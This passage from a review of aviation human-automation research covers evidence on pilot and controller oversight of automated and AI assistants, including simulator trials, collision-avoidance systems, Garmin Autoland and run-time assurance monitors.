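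In the cargo shift, only six of the 12 pilots with the procedure met the 10-second limit, compared with ten of the 12 without it. Five of the eight who had an upset and a usable audio recording began calling out their instruments before they had recovered, although they had been told to fly the aircraft first. A calming routine can therefore take up time the pilot needs. Piras, in *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck*, found that pilots applied a shorter routine more often after sudden upsets. That routine starts with "aviate", which should help pilots put flying first.

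One large European airline has taught a similar method since 2017. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 of its roughly 3,500 pilots. Of the 217 who had been startled or surprised in service, 39 per cent had used the method, and most of those found it moderately or very useful. The urge to act quickly was one reason for not using it. Vlaskamp and colleagues use the term "startle paradox" for the problem that the method is hardest to apply when it would help most. The pilots chose whether to answer the survey and judged the benefit themselves, so the survey is better evidence of whether crews use the method than of whether it works.

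### Handing tasks back to the operator

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between the operator and the machine during the operation. It can return a task to the operator at set times, or when the operator seems to have too little to do or to be losing track of the situation, and take it back when the workload rises.

In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. People flew a simple simulation for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. Until the middle of the second session, everyone did badly at catching the automation's failures. Then some people had to monitor the engines themselves for 10 minutes, while others had to do so only if they had been missing failures. When the automation resumed, both of these groups caught significantly more of its failures than before.

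Ten minutes of work is a quick remedy for inattention. The experiment measured whether people noticed failures, but not whether they could then fly the aircraft to safety.

In *Adaptive Automation of Human-Machine System Information-Processing Functions* (2005), Kaber, Wright and colleagues studied automation that responded to workload in a simplified air traffic control task. People coped better when the automation took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over analysis or decisions. A controller who gets a half-finished decision back has to reconstruct the reasons for it, and each handover can create confusion about whether the controller or the automation has the task, so that neither does it. A system that hands work back because it has reached its limits is riskier still, since it does so when the task is hardest.

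### Displays

The transparent displays that Endsley recommends could help operators take over faster. The best tests of such displays with pilots concern ice on the wings, which can make an aircraft stall. The right response depends on where the ice forms.

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared two displays for pilots dealing with icing. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display showed how to respond. Both helped when their information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the command display. It would therefore be better to show the machine's assessment of the situation than only its instruction, unless the pilot has no time to work out a response.

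In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested the effect of showing pilots how confident a decision aid was. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid based on a neural network. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

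That result is encouraging for learned systems in particular, but it depends on the confidence display being accurate. A network outside its operational design domain can give wrong outputs with high confidence, and the display would then make the pilot trust the network more. Neither experiment tested a display of the machine's next planned action.

Pilots also have to compare their instruments. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, one altimeter gave false readings while others in the cockpit were correct. Five of the 16 pilots weren't seen to check another altimeter, and all five left their assigned altitude.

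### Training for cockpits with AI

Recent work on preparing pilots for machine-learning assistants offers proposals but very little data. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, recommend simulator scenarios in which the assistant behaves ambiguously, so that pilots learn to voice their doubts and check them. They didn't test whether pilots trained this way catch more errors. Bahner and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect a benefit, but only for the kinds of failure the scenarios include.

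Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*, studied Turkish Airlines through interviews and internal documents. They say the airline's experience suggests that building such skills into training makes operations more resilient, but they report no measurements. The AI tools they describe help staff plan flights, crew rosters and maintenance, which has little to do with taking over an aircraft in seconds. However, their interviews suggest that staff may hesitate to challenge an AI recommendation when it isn't clear who is accountable for the decision.

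Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, argues that the industry has trained crews so thoroughly to follow procedures that they struggle when no procedure fits. Mohrmann proposes a role for pilots that combines following procedures with improvising, and compares it with past accidents. This comparison can show that the idea is plausible, but not that crews trained for the new role would have done better, because Mohrmann knew how each accident ended. The new measurements from 2025 and 2026 come from Chen and colleagues and from Vlaskamp and colleagues, and neither group studied AI.

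### Ranking the remedies

The table lists the remedy with the strongest evidence first. Experiments count most if pilots had to handle a failure and the researchers measured what happened to the aircraft.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable failure training | Controlled experiment, 20 airline pilots | Test straight after training, on related failures |
| Displays of the machine's confidence | Controlled experiment, 30 instructor pilots | One aid, one hazard |
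| Exposure to automation failures | Controlled experiments on students | Helps only with the failures shown |
| Practice in flying by hand | Tests of 126 and 16 airline pilots | No random assignment to practice |
| Handing tasks back at intervals | Laboratory experiment | Measured noticing, not recovery |
| Calming routines | Controlled experiment, 24 airline pilots | Better decisions but worse immediate control |
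| Training for AI-supported cockpits | Proposals and interviews | No measured effect |

The order of the first two is debatable because the evidence for each comes mainly from one small experiment. Calming routines rank low because the results were mixed, though the experiment was a good one. Hand-flying practice ranks fourth because the right trial is lacking, not because a trial found it useless. An airline could run the needed trial by giving a randomly chosen half of its pilots extra practice, including navigation without the computer, and testing all its pilots with an unannounced failure six months later.

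## Simulator trials of AI assistants and AI controllers

Trials of AI assistants usually put licensed pilots or controllers in a simulator with a prototype. They measure one or more of acceptance (whether people like the assistant and follow its advice), workload (how hard they have to work), performance (how well they do the task, for example how quickly they choose an airport), and safety (how often the person and the machine together fail to catch a hazard).

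The measures used in these trials don't always improve together. A pilot who follows every suggestion has high acceptance, low workload and fast decisions, but will also follow the wrong suggestions. Trials in which the assistant is sometimes wrong are therefore the most informative about oversight.

### Finished recommendations or help with reasoning

Zhang and colleagues ran a simulator trial in 2024 with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot flew three scenarios alone in a simulated Airbus A320, with one of four versions of a diversion assistant on a tablet. Every version showed a map and a table of nearby airports, and the simplest showed nothing else. The recommendation version ranked the airports once an emergency began and suggested up to three. The continuous version marked possible problems in yellow or red throughout the flight so that pilots could keep their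 own backup plan up to date, but it never recommended an airport. The fourth gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

In the third scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing and the assistant recommended Hanover. Its scoring did not include traffic, although many other aircraft bound for Hamburg would be heading for Hanover too. The pilots knew the AI used only the information in the table. The researchers counted it as over-reliance if a pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

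| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The remaining pilots chose Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer.

The difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant (p = 0.02, one-sided). The evidence that adding the hints protects pilots from a bad recommendation is weak. If the two versions with recommendations were equally risky, a gap at least as large as six against three would still occur about 16 per cent of the time.

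The hints also caused problems, because the assistant marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's. Pilots judged the runways fine but found the red hard to ignore. Some looked at Hanover because of it, so a display can evidently influence people without recommending anything.

The second scenario shows why acceptance is a poor measure of a recommendation's effect. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the assistant recommended diverting to Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this, but all 16 who saw the recommendation followed it. Seven of the eight pilots without AI also chose Casablanca, so the recommendation probably changed very little.

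Performance improved in some scenarios. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than pilots without AI. In the medical emergency, pilots with both hints and recommendations were 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, though this result was borderline. Pilots with recommendations alone were never clearly faster than those with hints alone, apparently because they had to check a suggestion they hadn't prepared for. Preparation helped less when events interrupted it, as when pilots spent several minutes securing the failed engine and the aircraft moved in the meantime.

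A real crew has two pilots, and the second might have asked about the traffic. The assistant also used a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, so the trial tested reliance on an opaque ranking rather than a learned system. One pilot compared the ideal assistant to a captain who holds back an opinion until the first officer has spoken. That would keep the two judgements independent, but the pilot would have no recommendation while still thinking.

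JARVIS, a later EU-funded project, has tested a cockpit assistant called AIR-DA with pilots in a simulator. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes how the team tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions and assessed their workload, situation awareness and trust. The article was published before the results. The team wants to know how far such an assistant could support flights with one pilot at the controls for part or all of the flight, so the size of any safety effect is important.

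### HAIKU's cockpit assistants

HAIKU, the European project behind the planned diversion assistant described earlier, developed assistants for six uses in aviation. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* records that all six had gone through a first round of validation by February 2024.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes FOCUS, an AI assistant meant to help a single pilot who has been startled, for example by a lightning strike. A machine-learning system detects startle from sensor readings of the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. FOCUS also uses an eye tracker to compare where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, given the emergency procedure and the state of the aircraft. If the pilot is neglecting the vertical speed, for example, FOCUS highlights that display, then moves on to the next item once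 the pilot has looked. The pilot can switch FOCUS off at any time.

Duchevet, Vo and colleagues report in *FOCUS* that the assistant also varies the brightness of the cockpit lighting to guide the pilot's breathing. They tried it with five qualified pilots in an A320 simulator, and the pilots welcomed it, which is evidence of acceptance. Kirwan reports that FOCUS helped airline pilots regain situation awareness and control quickly in two simulations. That would be a gain in performance, but Kirwan gives no figures.

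The calming routine that Landman and colleagues tested in 2020 improved pilots' decisions but worsened their immediate control of the aircraft. A breathing guide might do the same, so a trial of FOCUS should measure what happens to the aircraft in the first ten seconds. The trial should also include a case in which FOCUS misidentifies the emergency, because the highlight would then draw startled pilots to the wrong instrument when they are least able to question it.

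The project's diversion assistant, COMBI, learned from data. Kirwan says a crew needs 12 to 15 minutes to find a suitable airport by hand, while COMBI suggests up to three in less than a minute. The crew can ask why it chose them. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results, the crew will save less time than these figures imply, because they also have to check its suggestions.

### A tower assistant that acts unless the controller objects

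HAIKU's tower assistant, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), uses a neural network to plan the order in which aircraft use a single runway. For example, it may plan a take-off between two landings. If the second landing aircraft approaches faster than expected, the gap for the take-off becomes too small. ISA then moves the second landing ahead of the take-off and marks the change with arrows on the controller's electronic flight strips. If the controller does nothing for a short time, the new sequence takes effect.

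This puts the controller on the loop, although Kirwan places ISA in EASA's category 2A, cooperation, and describes its output as advice. Because the advice takes effect by default, a controller who misses it has effectively accepted it, which would not happen if it needed approval.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose ISA proposes 10,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong. The controller fails to notice one change in five and rejects 90 per cent of the wrong ones they notice.

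| | Change needs approval | Change takes effect unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes that take effect | 8 | 28 |
| Correct changes lost because nobody noticed them | 1,980 | 0 |
| Changes that take effect without the controller noticing | 0 | 2,000 |

The veto design loses no good changes when the controller is inattentive. That benefit could easily outweigh the 20 extra wrong changes if they only cause delays. But 2,000 changes take effect without the controller noticing. This is a hazard even when ISA is right, because the controller may then plan around a take-off that is no longer next.

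Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that some controllers in the first trial missed changes because they didn't see the arrows. Controllers also said they would probably use ISA when they were busy, partly to avoid losing their skills by relying on it all the time, but that is when they have the least time to notice a change and veto it.

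### Kirwan's requirements

Kirwan drew up 165 requirements for systems like these, of which 51 overlap with EASA's guidance. They fall into eight areas.

| Area | Requirements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Involving operators at every stage of design |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Who does what, and how the person keeps final authority |
| Sense-making | 44 | Shared situation awareness, trustworthy information, explanations, emergencies |
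| Communication | 21 | Dialogue, speech and gestures |
| Teamworking | 11 | How the person and the AI work together |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Detecting the AI's errors and recovering from them |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and how to teach them |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing |

The published counts add up to 167, so the list and the stated total differ slightly.

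Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan applied the requirements to FOCUS, COMBI and ISA, typically spending a full day with each design team. The team went through the requirements as questions and decided whether each one applied, whether the design met it, or whether it was too early to tell. For FOCUS, it was too early to answer many of the questions about training and organisation.

The FOCUS review raised 27 issues, including how to show whether the assistant was on, whether its highlights might interfere with other alerts, and how to keep a pilot who follows the highlights from losing the overall picture. Such issues are useful to find before building a product, and the teams said the reviews helped. But a list of issues shows how productive the review was and doesn't measure how much safer the revised design is.

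The reviews also depend on the judgement of people who want the design to succeed. One question for ISA was whether the system makes it clear when a situation that triggered an alert has been resolved. The review team answered yes because arrows appear on the strip, but it also noted that some participants had missed them, so an outside assessor might have answered no.

### The Human HAZOP

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. A group applies guide words such as "no", "late" or "other than" to each step of a process. At a valve, "no" might mean that nothing flows. The group then asks what could cause this, what would happen next and what would prevent it. A Human HAZOP applies the same method to tasks that people carry out. For human-machine teaming, the steps include the information that the person and the machine exchange.

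The group first needs a diagram of those steps. The one Kirwan and colleagues used for ISA shows, in order, what the controller thinks and does and what the AI calculates and displays. They applied both HAZOP and SHELL to ISA. SHELL examines procedures, equipment, surroundings and people in turn. The failures they describe came from SHELL, but most also fit HAZOP's guide words. The "late" row below is an added illustration.

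| Guide word | What could go wrong with ISA | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| No | The link to the display fails, so the controller sees an old sequence | A constant indication that the link works |
| Late | The controller notices a change after the time for a veto has passed | A quick way to undo it |
| Other than | Unannounced flying-school aircraft appear, with no strips and no place in the sequence | A way to fit them in once the controller adds strips |
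| Part of | A new controller takes over during a change and knows only some of it | A briefing on ISA in the handover checklist |

The first failure is especially a problem for a veto design because, when no arrows appear, the controller can't tell whether the sequence is unchanged or the link has failed.

A HAZOP finds only the failures that its participants can think of. Kirwan acknowledges that analysts have no way to predict when a particular learned system will fail and don't know how people and AI fail together. Kirwan suggests simulations lasting months, so that habits such as complacency have time to develop. This would also address a weakness of the short trials, in which everyone is still paying attention because the machine is new.

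### Advice in the controller's own style

Two controllers may solve the same conflict differently, one by changing an aircraft's altitude and the other by turning it. Some researchers think controllers reject good advice because it isn't what they would have done. MAHALO, a European project, tested this in simulations. It varied how closely the AI's solutions matched the controller's way of working and how much of its reasoning the AI showed, then examined the controllers' behaviour and survey answers. The team used the results to write guidelines on personalisation, transparency and the design of the system and its display.

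*Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, by Pham, Ali and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, cites work in which AI systems learn to imitate controllers' past solutions. Controllers generally preferred advice in their own style, though they also liked solutions that balanced that style with efficiency. The systems can also copy controllers' bad habits, such as turning aircraft more than necessary.

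A high acceptance rate has a drawback, because a system that copied a controller perfectly would have all its advice accepted but would never catch that controller's mistakes. Familiar advice is quicker to check, but that helps only if the system's errors differ from the controller's.

Pham and colleagues propose a "human-AI hybrid", in which the controller and the AI work as a single unit instead of keeping fixed roles. The AI would learn continuously from the controller's decisions, show what would happen under different solutions, and point out risks politely. It would monitor the controller's eyes and voice for signs of stress, take over more tasks when the controller was overloaded, and hand some back when the controller's attention drifted. The controller would still make the final decisions.

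The paper proposes this system but reports no trial of the complete version. Continuous learning would make such a trial hard to interpret, because a system tested in March might behave differently by June. Personalisation could also complicate shift changes, if the next controller takes over traffic that the AI has arranged to suit someone else.

CODA, a related adaptive assistant that predicts controllers' mental states, has been through a workshop, a small simulation and an exercise with controllers. The project reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and favourable comments on situation awareness. These results are for an early concept, which the project says moved from the first to the second of nine levels of technical maturity. Lower workload would make controllers safer if they used the spare attention to check the system, but the experiments on complacency give reason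 to doubt that they always would.

### Explanations by learned assistants

An assistant can show what it is doing, why, or how sure it is. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite two experiments that added these kinds of information one at a time and found that more transparency didn't necessarily lead to better results. In another experiment they cite, people found plain-language explanations the clearest and trusted an AI more when they thought it was easy to understand, though extra trust helps only if the AI is right.

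A learned system's explanation may also not describe how the system reached its answer. Kirwan considers such explanations approximations that operators can probably never trust completely, and recommends also giving pilots a safety overview that no AI has filtered.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots in Zhang and colleagues' trial asked what the system took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport. An explanation of the ranking wouldn't have exposed the error about Hanover, because the ranking was correct given the information in the table. A note beside the recommendation, such as "traffic not considered", might have exposed it. The pilots had heard this in general terms at the start, but a reminder at the moment of decision could work better, and a trial could easily test that.

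When ISA moves a landing ahead of a take-off, it can explain the change by showing that the gap for the take-off has become too small. The controller can check this against the radar without understanding the neural network.

### AI controllers in front of human examiners

Project Bluebird tests AI that controls traffic by itself. NATS, the UK air traffic control company, runs it with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test adapted from NATS's five-month initial course for trainee controllers. The AI controls simulated traffic in the same fictional sector that the trainees use. Instructors watch three half-hour exercises and write reports, and a certified assessor then grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination. The test doesn't cover radio communication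 or human factors.

To check whether the instructors agreed with each other, the researchers had at least seven of them grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by AI. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, which is moderate agreement. The instructors were about as consistent when grading the AI as when grading the trainees.

Of the two AI controllers tested, Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet its safety constraints. Neither is a learned system. In January 2025, Hawk failed all four areas (safety, controlling, planning and coordination), and Falcon passed only coordination. The developers revised Hawk using the instructors' comments, and in August 2025 it passed every area except safety.

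Hawk kept every pair of aircraft far enough apart in the August exercises, but it failed because the assessor found one unsafe clearance and six cases in which it hadn't ensured separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if they say nothing more, for example because the radio fails. Hawk sometimes left aircraft on courses that were safe only if everything went as predicted. It would have had a perfect score on a test that counted only losses of separation. Such a result would also have been weak evidence of safety, since 90 minutes without a loss is compatible with a true rate of up to two an hour, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit.

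The result also suggests that Hawk would be hard to supervise. The instructors found seven faults in 90 minutes, about one every 13 minutes, and none led to a loss of separation that would have made it obvious. Assessing Hawk was the instructors' only task. Bluebird hasn't tested whether a controller with other duties would find the faults, because its exercises assess the AI alone.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan to give another AI controller the same kind of test. Instructors would also grade how easy its solutions are to interpret, which matters more if people will have to oversee it.

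### How often operators catch wrong advice

Of these trials, Zhang and colleagues' gives the clearest figure. Seven of the sixteen pilots who saw the flawed recommendation of Hanover rejected it (44 per cent). With so few pilots, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. The figure also applies to only one kind of error, a reasonable-looking suggestion that leaves out an important fact.

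Kirwan's accounts of FOCUS, COMBI and ISA include no such rate. In a simulator experiment on another assistant, LISA, the comparison group used a voice-based language model that could look up aviation documents. Its use led directly to two crashes.

A trial with about 30 pilots in each group would give a better estimate. If hints really do cut the share of pilots who over-rely on a bad recommendation from six in eight to three in eight, a trial of that size would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Zhang and colleagues paid their pilots 150 euros each, so fees for 60 pilots would cost 9,000 euros, though recruiting that many would be harder than covering the fees.

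## Records from flight tests and systems in service

Records from service can show how often failures happen on real flights and what crews usually do about them, which simulator trials with staged failures can't. However, airlines and regulators document accidents far more thoroughly than accidents that people prevented.

### What pilots correct on normal flights

In 2013 a working group from the FAA and the aviation industry published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a review of how crews use cockpit automation. The group used accident and incident reports, along with notes that trained observers took in the cockpit on about 9,000 ordinary flights. It concluded that pilots frequently reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of flights.

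*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues at NASA, 2019) compares how often crews manage malfunctions with how often human error contributes to accidents. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jet airliners made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80 per cent of those accidents, it was a factor in about 310. If crews managed a malfunction on 20 per cent of flights, they did so on 48.8 million flights, or about 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

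This ratio doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevented, because many malfunctions are minor. Suppose one malfunction in 10,000 would have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing. Pilots would then have prevented about 4,900 accidents, or 16 for every accident to which human error contributed. If the share were one in a million, they would have prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310 accidents involving human error. Nobody knows the true share, and these estimates leave out the times when pilots corrected for bad weather or a controller's mistake.

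Accident records include only flights on which something went badly wrong, so studying all 310 accidents would not show how often other crews faced the same malfunction and landed normally. Flight recorders also cover normal flights, but they can only show that a crew slowed down early, not that the captain had noticed a storm near the runway. Holbrook and colleagues therefore recommend combining recorded data with what pilots and controllers say about their work.

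The 2013 review wasn't uniformly favourable to pilots. It also found that they sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene.

### Four ways to divide authority

The systems in the table give the machine different amounts of authority, and people have used all of them outside the simulator.

| System | What the machine does | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Selects a climb or descent to avoid another aircraft | Fly the manoeuvre, usually by hand |
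| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Takes control just before a crash | Fly freely until then, or override it |
| Garmin Autoland | Chooses an airport and lands | Start it or cancel it |
| SMART | Recommends changes to routes and schedules | Accept or reject each change |

### TCAS: the machine decides and the pilot acts

TCAS picks up replies from other aircraft's transponders, the radios that report their altitude. It estimates the time to the closest approach from the distance between the aircraft and how fast that distance is shrinking:

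time = distance / closing speed

Two airliners ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots would meet in 40 seconds. At typical cruising heights, TCAS issues an instruction when about 35 seconds remain, if it also predicts too little vertical separation. The time remaining can be misleading when aircraft drift together slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at ten knots would have three minutes left, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also issues an instruction when aircraft are closer than a set distance, regardless of the time left.

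The pilots usually get a traffic advisory first, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. TCAS then predicts how much vertical separation a climb and a descent would each produce. It chooses the direction that produces more, unless that would mean crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the other direction gives enough separation. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange their choices by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. The units keep updating their predictions and can strengthen or reverse an instruction.

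The predictions assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A pilot who has 35 seconds' warning and responds after five can change height by 750 feet, ignoring the time needed to reach that speed. If two aircraft start at the same height, the outcome depends on how both crews respond.

| Response | Separation after 35 seconds |
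|---|---|
| Both follow their instructions | 1,500 feet |
| One follows, the other stays level | 750 feet |
| One follows, the other takes 20 seconds to start | 1,125 feet |
| One follows, the other goes the wrong way | 0 feet |

A real TCAS might reverse its instructions in the last case, but by then the pilots would have less time to respond.

In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, Kuchar and Drumm (2007), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, compared the designers' assumption about how pilots would respond with radar recordings from the Boston area. Only 13 per cent of the pilots' responses were as quick and strong as assumed. In 63 per cent of cases, pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in the remaining 24 per cent they moved in the opposite direction.

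The 24 per cent is alarming, but it may include encounters with little risk of collision. Near an airport, a pilot may have a light aircraft in sight and know that it will pass safely below. But a pilot can also look at the wrong aircraft, and TCAS cannot distinguish between the two cases.

These figures are also nearly 20 years old. A later version of the software replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had misread, with "level off". Airbus has introduced an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre. Both changes should improve compliance, and airlines can check whether they have by comparing TCAS instructions with flight recorder data.

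Pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, a rule that became much more prominent after the Überlingen collision of 2002. Leaving the manoeuvre to pilots lets them reject a bad instruction, but the system's protection then depends on their reacting correctly to something they rarely experience.

### The F-16: the machine takes control at the last moment

Fighter pilots can fly into the ground when they concentrate on a target, lose track of which way is up, or pass out in a hard turn. Because a warning won't help an unconscious pilot, the US Air Force gave its F-16s the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5g).

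Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list the requirements for the automatic ground collision avoidance system in order of priority as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots have good reasons to dive at the ground. A system that kept pulling the aircraft out of deliberate dives would be useless for training and dangerous in combat.

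To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS acts later than a pilot would. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the automatic recovery started at that moment, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when waiting any longer would bring the path within a safety margin of the ground.

A simplified calculation shows how late that can be. If the aircraft keeps a constant speed v and pulls up at n times the force of gravity g from a dive at an angle γ, the height it loses is:

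height lost = (v² / g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1))

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) in a 45-degree dive loses about 450 metres of altitude during a 5g pull-out. It loses another 177 metres for every second of delay before the pull, so a pilot who needs two seconds to react has to detect the danger about 350 metres higher than an automatic system that reacts almost instantly.

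The same manoeuvre would be unsuitable for an airliner. Airliners typically have to withstand 2.5g, and one pulling up at that load would lose about 1,140 metres of height. The system would therefore have to take over much earlier, when the pilots might still be about to recover by themselves, and it would interfere more often.

Auto GCAS entered the F-16 fleet in autumn 2014. By 2023, according to Hobbs and Li, it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. This is unusually direct evidence of a safety benefit, though not of AI performance, because the system contains no machine learning. Investigators can see from the recorded flight path that the aircraft was seconds from the ground with no sign of a recovery. In one case the Air Force made public, a student pilot had passed out in a turn and the F-16 was diving steeply when the system pulled it up. It is much harder to establish what would otherwise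 have happened to an airliner whose crew spent ten minutes dealing with a faulty pump.

We can't tell from the count what fraction of impending crashes the system prevents. We would also need to know how many F-16s hit the ground despite having it, and whether pilots take more risks because they know it is there.

Pilots can switch off an automatic ground collision system. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which a pilot said that one mistake by the system would probably be enough to make pilots do this. Suppose a version that intervened early would prevent 95 per cent of crashes when switched on, but pilots used it on only 60 per cent of flights. If crashes were equally likely on all flights, it would prevent 57 per cent of them. A version that waited longer and prevented 85 per cent would be better if pilots always left it on.

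### Autoland: the machine flies and the pilots can cancel

Garmin's Autoland is for small aircraft that may have only one pilot. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot is incapacitated, and it can also start by itself. It chooses an airport based on factors such as distance, fuel, weather and runway length. It then flies there, makes radio calls, lands and stops. Like Auto GCAS, it is conventional automation rather than a learned system.

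The first reported use of Autoland in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air 200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland started automatically, sent controllers a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

Early reports repeated that the pilot had been incapacitated. Buffalo River Aviation, the operator, later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. They had chosen to leave Autoland on and monitor it because they faced mountains, icing and uncertainty about the aircraft's condition. They were therefore on the loop and could have taken over.

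Automatic activation makes sense after a loss of cabin pressure because lack of oxygen impairs judgement, and pilots who need help may not realise it. Pilots who are still capable can cancel the activation.

The landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test programme, in bad conditions and with other traffic to clear out of the way. Unlike in the F-16 saves, it isn't clear that the system prevented a crash, since the pilots might have landed safely by themselves. A single success also provides almost no evidence of how often Autoland would fail. The event is more informative about communication, because controllers heard that the pilot was incapacitated when two conscious pilots were supervising the machine. Anyone planning to help by radio was therefore misinformed about who was available. A message such as "emergency landing system active, pilot condition unknown" would have been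 more accurate.

### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted monitor takes control from a more complex system when that system is about to break a safety limit. Hobbs and Li call the monitor a "white box", which engineers can fully inspect, and the system it monitors a "black box", which they can't. In the F-16 the black box is the pilot, but engineers can also use this arrangement when the black box is a neural network.

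For an aircraft that a neural network is flying, one version works like this:

1. The network proposes a command, such as a steeper descent.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it followed the command.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft within every limit from that point on.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes control.
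5. Once the aircraft is safely away from the limit, the network may get control back.

The third step is easy to get wrong. It isn't enough to check whether the aircraft is above its minimum height, because an aircraft in a steep dive can be above that height and already unable to stop before reaching it. The monitor therefore needs R, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits. A state includes position, speed and direction. If x′ is the predicted state after the network's command, the rule is:

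command = the network's, if x′ is in R; otherwise the backup's

If the predictions are right and the aircraft starts inside R, the backup can rescue it from anywhere the network takes it. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the backup work, but not that the network always does. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely route to approving advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove more about neural networks themselves.

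The monitor protects only against hazards that somebody has expressed as limits. "Stay 300 metres above the ground" is much easier to express as a limit than "Don't choose an airport that everyone else is diverting to", so run-time assurance would help less with the mistake about Hanover in the diversion trial than with a bad landing. Limits can also conflict, for example when pulling up to avoid a hill would put the aircraft in another's path.

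The arrangement can also fail if the network and the monitor share a faulty altimeter. When the backup takes over, the supervising pilot has to understand a different system. This is easier if the backup's manoeuvre is simple. F-16 pilots know that Auto GCAS will roll the wings level and pull up, so they don't have to work out what it is doing.

### Learned agents in a real fighter

The clearest flight tests of learned controllers took place in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, so it also suits tests of new controllers. In December 2022, AI agents flew it for more than 17 hours. Some were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself to get more reward.

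By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights for Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. That month it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks in which the two aircraft approached each other nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI, but DARPA reported in April 2024 that they hadn't needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had automatic limits that could return it to its normal flight controls. The agents had to follow the same safety rules as human pilots in training, including minimum distances from the other aircraft.

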